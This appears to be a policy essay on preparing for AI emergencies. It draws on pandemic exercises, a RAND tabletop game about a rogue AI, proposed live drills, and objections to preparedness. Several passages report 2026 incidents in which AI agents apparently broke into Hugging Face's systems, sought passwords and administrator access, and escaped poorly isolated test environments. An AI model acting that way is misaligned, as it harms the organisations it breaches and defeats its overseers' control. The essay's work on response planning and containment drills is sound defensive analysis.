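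A government audit from June 2020 found that officials had fully addressed 8 of the 22 detailed lessons from Cygnus, had partly addressed 6, and were still working on the other 8. Some of the finished work was useful. The influenza pandemic law that officials drafted after Cygnus became the starting point for the Coronavirus Act 2020. They had also reviewed "sleeping" research contracts, which the government can activate in an emergency, and used one in 2020 to study how the public received official messages.

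Each of those successes, such as a draft law or a contract, could be finished and stored until it was needed. More hospital and social care capacity would have required money and attention every year, and the government's attention had moved elsewhere. For AI, a government could similarly draft emergency powers and sign standing agreements soon after an exercise, but it would find it harder to keep a technical team ready for years.

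The exercise may also have done some harm. Cygnus had exposed serious failures, but Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, told the inquiry that hearing about it and the readiness board had reassured him that "essentially everything was in hand".

Cygnus also had a narrow scenario. Its designers considered only influenza and did not ask how to prevent widespread transmission. A smaller exercise in 2016, Alice, dealt with the coronavirus disease MERS. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, nobody in the health department or its public health agency considered the two exercises together and asked how the UK might stop a new disease from spreading on the scale of a pandemic. Local governments, which would have had to do much of the work, did not hear of Alice until 2022. Parallel Parliament's *Exercise Cygnus* (2020) records a minister's reply in May 2020 to a question about publishing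 the findings of Cygnus. She said that her department "does not routinely publish reports on exercises".

The American exercise, Crimson Contagion, ended in August 2019. In its scenario, tourists returning from China brought a new influenza virus to the United States, where it infected 110 million people and killed 586,000. Players from federal agencies and 12 states were unsure which agency was in charge and found that the country could not make enough masks and other medical supplies. The New York Times published the findings from a draft report in March 2020. By then both problems had appeared in a real pandemic. The White House changed the leader of the response twice within two months, and states were bidding against each other for masks and ventilators.

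President Trump signed an order in September 2019 to modernize influenza vaccine production, but officials had not fixed the supply and leadership problems. They had only about five months between the exercise and the first American case, so Crimson Contagion is weak evidence of whether they would have acted with more time. The UK is a better test because it had more than three years after Cygnus.

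Both exercises were accurate about some of the weaknesses they examined. This supports using exercises to find problems, but offers much less support for the idea that governments then fix them. The inquiry wants a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years and a published action plan within six months, according to Patient Safety Learning's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry Module 1* (2024). Even publishing the findings may take longer than that. Civil Service World's *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report* says the government aims to publish within three months, but may take up to 12 months for the largest exercises.

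### What a game leaves out

The designers of an exercise choose the type of emergency in advance. RAND chose to emphasize loss of control and gave the agents robots and factories, so players unsurprisingly asked for a way to disable robots. If the agents had instead quietly earned money and rented servers, players might have asked for bank records.

Players also know they are in an exercise, so they expect something to go wrong and pay attention to every odd detail. In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff traced suspicious activity to a test and let the test continue. A tabletop exercise would probably not have exposed this weakness, because the players would have known from the start that the activity mattered. Players also don't risk losing their jobs if they decide to shut down a bank by mistake.

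RAND ran the exercise only four times, and the players were not typical. Of the 50 players, 33 were analysts at RAND or elsewhere, and 17 were current or former officials. In one run, 11 of the 12 players were analysts, who may share many of the designers' assumptions. Players in all four runs wanted to cooperate with China against the rogue AI. But even if only half of all possible groups would want this, four out of four groups would want it about 6% of the time (0.5^4).

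There is also no control group. Nobody knows how the UK would have done in 2020 without Cygnus, and the draft law was a benefit only if officials would not otherwise have written one quickly. RAND could include a control group in its own exercises. Smith and colleagues plan to rerun the scenario and may give players new tools, such as a way to trace the attack rapidly. If they randomly assigned groups to play with or without the tool, they could measure whether it changed players' decisions. They would need many more than four groups, and they still would not learn whether the tool would work on a real AI system.

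### Drills with real equipment

Some parts of a response can be rehearsed without imagining an adversary. A company can stop a live service as a drill, and an official can call an emergency number at three in the morning to see who answers.

Large internet companies already switch off working equipment on purpose. Netflix built a program called Chaos Monkey that shuts down its servers at random, so that engineers have to design services that survive the loss. Facebook has taken whole data centers offline as a drill, and its engineers said this helped them restore service after the October 2021 outage. But they had never practiced losing the network connecting all their data centers, which is what happened that day.

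AI companies and governments could hold similar drills. The frequencies below are suggestions based on how quickly each arrangement is likely to go out of date.

| Drill | What it would test | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Call the emergency contacts without warning | Whether somebody with authority answers | Weekly |
| Plant signs of an escape in the monitoring records | Whether staff notice and tell the right person | Monthly |
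| Hide a harmless, marked model on the company's servers | How long staff take to find every copy | Every three months |
| Stop a live model and move its users to another | Whether the shutdown works and customers can cope | Every three months |
| Switch off one section of a data center, including its backup power | Whether operators know the procedure | Yearly |
| Run a hospital department without its AI tools for a day | Whether the fallback is really separate | Yearly |
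| Trace and stop a harmless test program in several countries | Whether governments can act together | Every two or three years |

Frequent drills also give better evidence. If a contact has answered n test calls in a row, the failure rate could still plausibly be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/n),

because at that rate there would be a 5% chance of n successes in a row. After 12 monthly calls, the failure rate could still be 22%. It takes about 300 successful calls to bring this below 1%, or 25 years of monthly calls. The United States and Russia have traditionally tested their hotline every hour, which would produce 300 tests in less than two weeks. A successful call shows only that the line works and somebody answers.

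Drills can also maintain a response to the wrong threat. According to the 2020 audit, the UK's public health agency ran twice-yearly tests of its National Pandemic Flu Service, which gives people access to antiviral drugs. The service was presumably working well when COVID-19 arrived, but its drugs were for influenza.

Live drills are risky because participants may mistake them for real emergencies. In January 2018, a worker at Hawaii's emergency management agency mistook a drill for a real attack and sent a missile warning to phones across the state. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction. Organizers can reduce this risk by having a second person who knows about the drill confirm any action that is hard to undo. The people who have to notice the problem should not be told about the drill.

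Defenders can also practice against a real AI system in a closed network. When the AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's models on its hardest simulated company network, nobody was defending the network. The institute could repeat the test with defenders who had to detect the model, cut it off and find anything it left behind. Unlike RAND's facilitator, the institute would not have to decide whether a countermeasure worked, because the model would either get past it or not. The defenders would still be learning from a current model, so the institute would need to repeat the exercise with each new one.

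## Is it a mistake to prepare for speculative threats?

Drills and registers cost money, and the AI system that would justify them may never exist. Critics have raised seven main objections to preparing for it. The table shows how much preparation each objection would rule out if it were right, and how the events of 2026 affected it.

| Objection | What it would rule out | Effect of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
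| Plans reassure people without working | Plans that nobody has tested | Stronger |
| Imagined disasters draw attention away from present harms | Spending that helps only in an imagined disaster | Weaker |
| A tiny chance of vast harm can justify anything | Measures that make sense only if the harm is vast | Somewhat weaker |
| General resilience is better than plans for superintelligence | Plans that assume superintelligence | Little change |
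| Governments abuse emergency powers | Broad legal powers | Little change |
| Being prepared encourages recklessness | Potentially all preparation | Slightly stronger |
| No response works against a superintelligent system | All responses to such a system, but not prevention | Mixed |

### Plans that reassure without working

In 1989, after the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska, the sociologist Lee Clarke went there to study the response. At the public library in Valdez, he found that the town had a plan for a nuclear attack but none for a large oil spill. In *Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response—or Lack Thereof—in the Gulf*, Clarke recalls telling a former oil worker that the plans he was studying "read like fantasy documents", a term he came to use for plans that promise more than anyone can deliver.

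The oil industry had claimed it could deal with a spill of 8.4 million gallons. In one forecast for a 4,000-barrel spill, skimmers would collect 1,000 barrels and crews would recover 1,500 of the 1,600 that reached the shore, for a total of 62.5% of the oil. Clarke would call 20% a success, and he says nobody has ever recovered that much of a spill on open water. The planners had applied assumptions from small spills in fairly sheltered water to large spills with little change.

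Clarke's book *Mission Improbable* (1999) describes about a dozen such cases, including the US Postal Service's plan for operating after a nuclear war. Members of Congress questioned that plan, asking who would be left to write letters. Guillén (2001), in a review, thinks the book's main contribution is to explain how these plans make uncertainty seem like an acceptable risk. For example, an electric utility often restores power after storms, so it bases its plan for a nuclear accident on that experience, which makes an accident that nobody knows how to handle seem manageable.

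This directly challenges all-hazards planning, which also reuses what worked in ordinary disasters. Some of that carries over, such as a duty roster, which is as useful in an AI emergency as in a storm. But a storm passes by itself, and a planner who assumes a rogue AI will too is repeating the oil industry's mistake of relying on what worked before. A developer makes the same mistake if it knows how to stop a model on its own servers and assumes that much the same steps would work once the model had spread to other people's.

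The 2026 incidents make Clarke's criticism more convincing because staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had relied on test environments being cut off from the internet when they were not.

Clarke does not oppose planning. He thinks planning for the unprecedented is hard but possible, and Guillén notes that he also describes disasters in which realistic plans reduced the harm. *Worst Cases* (Clarke, 2005) argues for more thinking about the worst that could happen. According to the summary of Clarke's *Mission Improbable*, he wants organizations to admit what they cannot control. Vermeer admits such limits in a study of responses to a rogue AI, which concludes that none of its three options is likely to be reliable. A company that promises to contain its models but has never shown outsiders a drill is not admitting such limits.

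Reports written after a disaster can have the same fault. Birkland (2009), in *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents*, argues that they are often written to prove that somebody in authority has done something. OpenAI claims that its new monitoring would have caught the July break-in a day early. This may well be true, but a surprise drill would be better evidence.

### When every failure leads to more preparation

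The anthropologist Stephen Collier and the sociologist Andrew Lakoff have studied preparedness as a way of governing. Their book *The Government of Emergency* describes how, during the Depression, the Second World War and the Cold War, American officials and experts came to see the country as a set of vital, vulnerable systems and invented the tools that planners still use to protect them. These tools suit threats like AI because preparedness, as Lakoff (2007) explains in *Preparing for the Next Emergency*, typically deals with events whose probability nobody can calculate.

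Preparedness can hardly fail by its own standards. In *Succeeding through Failure*, an interview with Nucho, Lakoff says that it "succeeds even when it fails", because officials respond to a failure with more exercises and better warning systems instead of asking whether preparedness was the right approach.

In an essay for the Social Science Research Council, Lakoff uses the example of Hurricane Katrina. He points out that a major hurricane was number 10 on the US government's list of 15 planning scenarios. After the response to Katrina failed, he expected officials to work on evacuation plans, flood defenses and coordination. Poverty and lack of health insurance also helped turn the storm into a catastrophe, but planners do not treat them as measures of readiness.

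An AI exercise can have the same blind spot. Players might find that a hospital cannot cope when its AI supplier shuts down, and recommend a better backup. They are less likely to ask whether the hospital should depend on that supplier, or whether the developer should have built the model.

This seems a good reason to be wary of exercises, but not to give them up. According to the publisher's description of a later book by Lakoff, existing plans let American officials act quickly at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic but also left significant blind spots. One remedy would be to agree beforehand that failure will have a consequence other than more preparation. For example, if a developer twice failed to find every copy of a marked model in a drill, a regulator could forbid it to train a larger one.

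### Do imagined disasters crowd out real ones?

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, argues that fear of superintelligence distracts from existing harms, such as job losses, bias and the concentration of computing power in a few companies. He thinks this fear diverts money and attention toward forms of governance that are "impossible to design without the threatened entity". He also thinks it lets the largest companies present themselves as the only credible guardians of safety and makes the public accept present harms as necessary to avoid an apocalypse.

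*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested part of this claim with more than 10,000 people in the United States and the UK. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its present harms or benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about bias, misinformation or jobs. According to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, participants remained much more concerned about present risks.

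Even good evidence about what people worry about after reading headlines doesn't show how governments spend money. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) cites a 2023 analysis that found organizations working on present harms still received funding after extinction became a public topic, and search interest in AI ethics held steady or grew. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) still leaves open the question of the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

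The most serious objection to preparing for speculative threats is probably that it takes planners' time away from other work. Before COVID-19, the UK paused some of its pandemic planning to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal, but it left with one. A small team that spends a year on rogue AI will likewise neglect something else.

American preparations for bioterrorism offer a longer record. After somebody mailed anthrax to politicians and journalists in 2001, the US government decided to vaccinate hundreds of thousands of health workers against smallpox, a disease that had not occurred naturally since 1977. *Plagues, Public Health, and Politics* calls the science behind the decision "shaky at best". Side effects ended the program after about 40,000 health workers had been vaccinated, according to *A Historical Review of Military Medical Strategies for Fighting Infectious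 Diseases*. *The pitfalls of bioterrorism preparedness* (Cohen, Gould and Sidel, 2004) attributes several deaths to the program and finds no clear evidence that there was ever a threat of exposure.

New York City started planning in early 1999 how to give out antibiotics after an anthrax attack, when that threat was still speculative. *An Ounce of Prevention is a Ton of Work* (Blank, Moskin and Zucker, 2003) reports that this groundwork let the health department respond rapidly to six anthrax incidents in 2001. Much of what helped was mundane, such as short medical forms and a separate station for each task. Even a novel can prompt useful preparation. According to *Public Health Emergency Preparedness After COVID‐19*, President Clinton reportedly read one about bioterrorism in 1998 and then pushed for a stockpile of medical supplies and a plan for pandemic influenza.

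New York had prepared to act if an attack came, while the smallpox program exposed healthy people to side effects before anyone knew whether an attack would come. Installing an off switch in an AI system is like New York's plan, and deleting a useful model because it might one day become dangerous is more like the smallpox vaccinations.

The break-ins of 2026 weakened the distraction argument because they turned part of the imagined threat into a present harm. El Louadi listed the misalignment of superintelligence as a risk with no observed impact. That is still true of superintelligence, but AI agents have now broken into companies' systems without anyone asking them to.

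*The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (Archer, 2026), written with Nobel Suhendra, disputes that these agents had gone rogue. It argues that a truly general intelligence would notice when carrying out an instruction had become absurd and would question it, so a model that carries on is showing the limits of its intelligence. One of Anthropic's models did stop when it concluded that its target was real, which suggests that the limit is not absolute. Hugging Face had to remove the agents whether or not they understood what they were doing. If the essay is right, planners should expect more accidental incidents than adversarial ones, and circuit breakers would be more useful than trying to outwit an AI system.

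### Tiny chances of vast harm

Suppose an event has a one in a billion chance of killing all 8 billion people alive. The expected number of deaths is eight. If the event would also prevent 10^16 future people from living, the expected loss rises to 10 million lives, and almost any expense to prevent it seems justified. In 2007, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute that became MIRI, called this problem Pascal's mugging. In his example, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to kill an enormous number of people by magic if refused. The threat is almost certainly empty, but the stranger can always make up for its low probability by naming a larger number.

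Most people who plan for AI emergencies would reply that they do not think the probability is tiny. But if the case for preparing depends on a large estimate, that estimate needs good support. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that the policy attention existential risk from AI now receives requires a correspondingly strong argument, and challenges one of the two leading candidates. That candidate holds that AI systems with very different goals would all seek power, because power helps with nearly any goal. The July break-in lends it some support, since agents that were apparently only trying to find out how a test was graded went looking for passwords and administrator access. That support is limited because OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around obstacles.

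Planners can avoid much of this dispute by leaving extinction out of the calculation. Suppose a register of data centers with tested off switches costs $100 million a year. If there is a 5% chance each year of an AI incident that would cost $10 billion, and the register would reduce the damage by 30%, it is worth

0.05 × $10 billion × 0.3 = $150 million a year.

These numbers are invented, but a government could argue about them as it argues about flood defenses. The register is worth its cost even to somebody who thinks human extinction is impossible.

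Some measures fail this test, and for them the objection seems right. Setting off hundreds of nuclear explosions in space could make sense only if the alternative were close to extinction, and the explosions might start a nuclear war. Acting and not acting would then both carry a small chance of vast harm, so expected value would depend entirely on which of two unknowable numbers is larger.

### General resilience or plans for superintelligence

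*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI to world-changing technologies like electricity and the internet rather than to a separate species. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organizational change will set the pace of AI's effects. AI might speed up drug discovery, for example, while clinical trials still take years.

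They conclude that society should rely on many defenses, and that making AI systems behave as intended is only one of these. Resilience, which they call the most neglected, "must become central". They criticize the heads of AI companies for assuming that superintelligence will overcome every obstacle, and some of the industry's strongest opponents for making the same assumption and therefore concentrating on slowing AI down.

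Emergency planners already accept much of this. Chorev and Predd want leaders to have adaptable plans whether they are bullish or bearish about AI. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) expects a future between abundance and extinction, with "normal AI accidents". He takes the idea from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly connected systems because nobody can foresee how small failures will combine.

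Jackson adds an economic argument for resilience. Suppose one country gains $100 billion a year from AI and loses $40 billion to accidents, while a slower country gains $80 billion and loses $10 billion. The slower country is $10 billion a year better off. In a survey he cites, only one in five companies said it had a mature way of governing autonomous agents, so most have room to improve.

The remaining disagreement is about how quickly AI can cause harm. A hospital needs time to choose, test and learn to use an AI system before it benefits. OpenAI's agents gained administrator-level access at Hugging Face within hours, without Hugging Face having to adopt them or any institution having to change. Slow organizations therefore limit AI's benefits more reliably than its attacks. Kapoor and colleagues could fairly answer that organizations still had much influence over what happened in July,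 since OpenAI had seen warning signs for weeks.

General resilience also doesn't provide every tool a response needs. The pilot study by Mengesha and colleagues suggested that governments could improvise much less of the response to a loss of control than of the response to a cyberattack. Good paper records can get a hospital through a shutdown, but they can't help anyone find the servers where a model is running. So most of the money should probably go to general resilience, as Kapoor and colleagues argue, but a few specialized tools are still worth building. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, which is a reason to build these tools.

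### Emergency powers that outlast the emergency

The social theorist Elaine Scarry argues that governments often falsely claim there is no time for ordinary deliberation, and many cases support her suspicion. The Rumpus' *Emergency Thinking* (2011) quotes her view that thinking and emergency action are "deeply compatible".

In March 1933 President Roosevelt declared a national emergency over a banking crisis. Forty years later, a Senate committee found that it and three other emergencies were still in force, giving the president about 470 special powers. Curley's *Emergency-War Machine* traces how the temporary emergency management of those years turned into lasting machinery for governing future emergencies. In 1976 Congress passed a law under which each emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, but presidents routinely renew them. The emergency over Iran that President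 Carter declared in November 1979 was still in force more than 45 years later.

Governments also use emergency powers against people who have nothing to do with the emergency. France declared a state of emergency after the terrorist attacks in Paris in November 2015, and within weeks the police used it to put 24 climate activists under house arrest. The state of emergency lasted almost two years, and before it ended, Parliament wrote several of the emergency powers into ordinary law.

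Officials might also misuse a power to stop AI systems, either to punish a company that had offended them or to cut off a chatbot that repeated unwelcome news. The events of 2026 did not test this, because no government used emergency powers to stop an AI system.

Most preparation does not require the power to rule by decree. Collier and Lakoff (2015), in *Vital Systems Security*, argue that preparedness lets governments handle emergencies "as a normal part of constitutional government". A register, a drill or a standing agreement with a cloud company gives nobody that power. Having these ready may even make governments less tempted to seek broader powers in a panic.

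If a new legal power is necessary, its limits matter. Canada once relied on the sweeping War Measures Act, but in 1988 it made such powers subject to review, according to the blog of PRIO, a Norwegian peace research institute. In February 2022 the Canadian government used the replacement law against truckers who were blocking central Ottawa, and had banks freeze some of their accounts. It gave up the powers after nine days, but a federal court did not rule the decision to use them unjustified until January 2024. The American and Canadian experience suggests that someone other than the president or minister should have to approve each renewal of a power to shut down AI, and that a court should review the order within days.

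### Does being prepared encourage recklessness?

People may put less effort into preventing a failure if they believe an effective plan exists for dealing with it. Guillén suspects that this is the real effect of unrealistic plans, or "fantasy documents", although he thinks Clarke never quite settles the question. Clarke and Perrow studied the Shoreham nuclear power station on Long Island, and argue that organizations use such plans to justify increasingly complex systems to themselves and others.

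AI developers have a similar incentive. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards and then released Astra despite the model's possible "Critical" rating. That may have been the right decision, but it shows how protective measures can become the reason to go ahead with a release. The OpenAI Foundation, which is tied to the company, has committed $25 billion to what it calls societal resilience, according to *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* (Woollaston, 2026). The money could do a great deal of good, but it could also help persuade lawmakers that society is ready for faster development.

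Preparation can also create danger more directly. The FBI concluded that the anthrax in the 2001 letters came from an Army scientist who worked on defenses against it, though he died before any trial. Cohen and colleagues argue that the illnesses and deaths might not have occurred if laboratories had not been doing such work. The attack on Hugging Face likewise began in a test of how dangerous OpenAI's models were.

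Whether preparation does more good than harm depends on how well it works. If a response reduces the damage from each incident by a share r, total damage stays the same when the number of incidents is multiplied by

1 ÷ (1 − r).

A response that halves the damage from each incident is worthwhile unless it makes developers reckless enough to double the number of incidents. One that cuts damage by 10% loses its value if incidents rise by about 11%. A fantasy document doesn't reduce damage at all, so any recklessness it encourages only adds harm. Nobody seems to have measured how much preparation increases recklessness among AI developers, and people who invoke this effect have not shown that it is large.

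A government could perhaps reverse the incentive by requiring companies to prepare before they proceed, as American regulators did with nuclear power. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, they would not license a nuclear plant without a workable evacuation plan. In 1983 the county around the Shoreham plant concluded that it could not evacuate its residents safely and refused to take part. The plant cost about $6 billion and never went into commercial operation. An AI developer might have to show that it can find and stop every copy of a model before it may train a more capable one. A developer that prepared badly would then lose time and money.

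### Is any response useless against superintelligence?

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue that people could not stop a superintelligent system once it existed. Yudkowsky has often compared this to playing a leading chess program, where an amateur can predict that the program will win without being able to predict its moves. A response plan covers only the actions its writers anticipated, and if the first failure kills everyone, nobody can improve the plan afterward. On this view, effort should go into making sure no one builds such a system.

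El Louadi objects that the book relies on philosophical argument and thought experiments. His evidence ends in November 2025, before AI models took over the AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network and found weaknesses in widely used cryptography. Those results make it more plausible that a future system could defeat any defense people prepare. Hugging Face removed hundreds of agents from its systems at the end of the July attack, but this is only weak evidence against that view because the agents were trying to learn about a test rather than to survive.

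The chess comparison, however, assumes that both sides start with equal resources. Even an amateur can beat a much stronger player who starts with few enough pieces, and an AI system running on one monitored machine, with no network connection or money, is at a similar disadvantage. The comparison becomes more accurate as the system copies itself and gains accounts and allies, so it is a stronger argument against late responses than against early ones.

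How to divide effort between prevention and response depends on whether a response can work at all. The chance of catastrophe is roughly

chance that prevention fails × chance that the response then fails.

If those chances are 10% and 90%, the result is 9%. Lowering the first to 9% brings the result down to 8.1%, and lowering the second to 80% brings it down to 8%, so both are worth doing. If no response could ever work, the second chance stays at 100% and only prevention can lower the result. Yudkowsky and Soares may be right about that for a superintelligent system that has escaped. For the weaker systems that come first, events in 2026 gave some reason to think a quick response can limit the damage.

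MIRI's proposals also overlap with preparation for less speculative threats. Its researchers would use their Off Switch mainly to halt development before a superintelligent system exists, but responders would need much of the same equipment if a weaker system escaped.

Prevention may not be available in time either. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports how 24 American experts judged 11 kinds of legal and policy measures. The experts thought comprehensive federal action was unlikely within five to ten years. They considered mandatory audits, mandatory standards and government restrictions the least promising measures, and preferred voluntary standards and rewards for finding and disclosing risks. They gave their views in January and February 2025, well before the break-ins, when several of the bills now in Congress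 would have seemed less likely. But the worldwide halt MIRI wants would be much harder to achieve than any of the measures these experts doubted.
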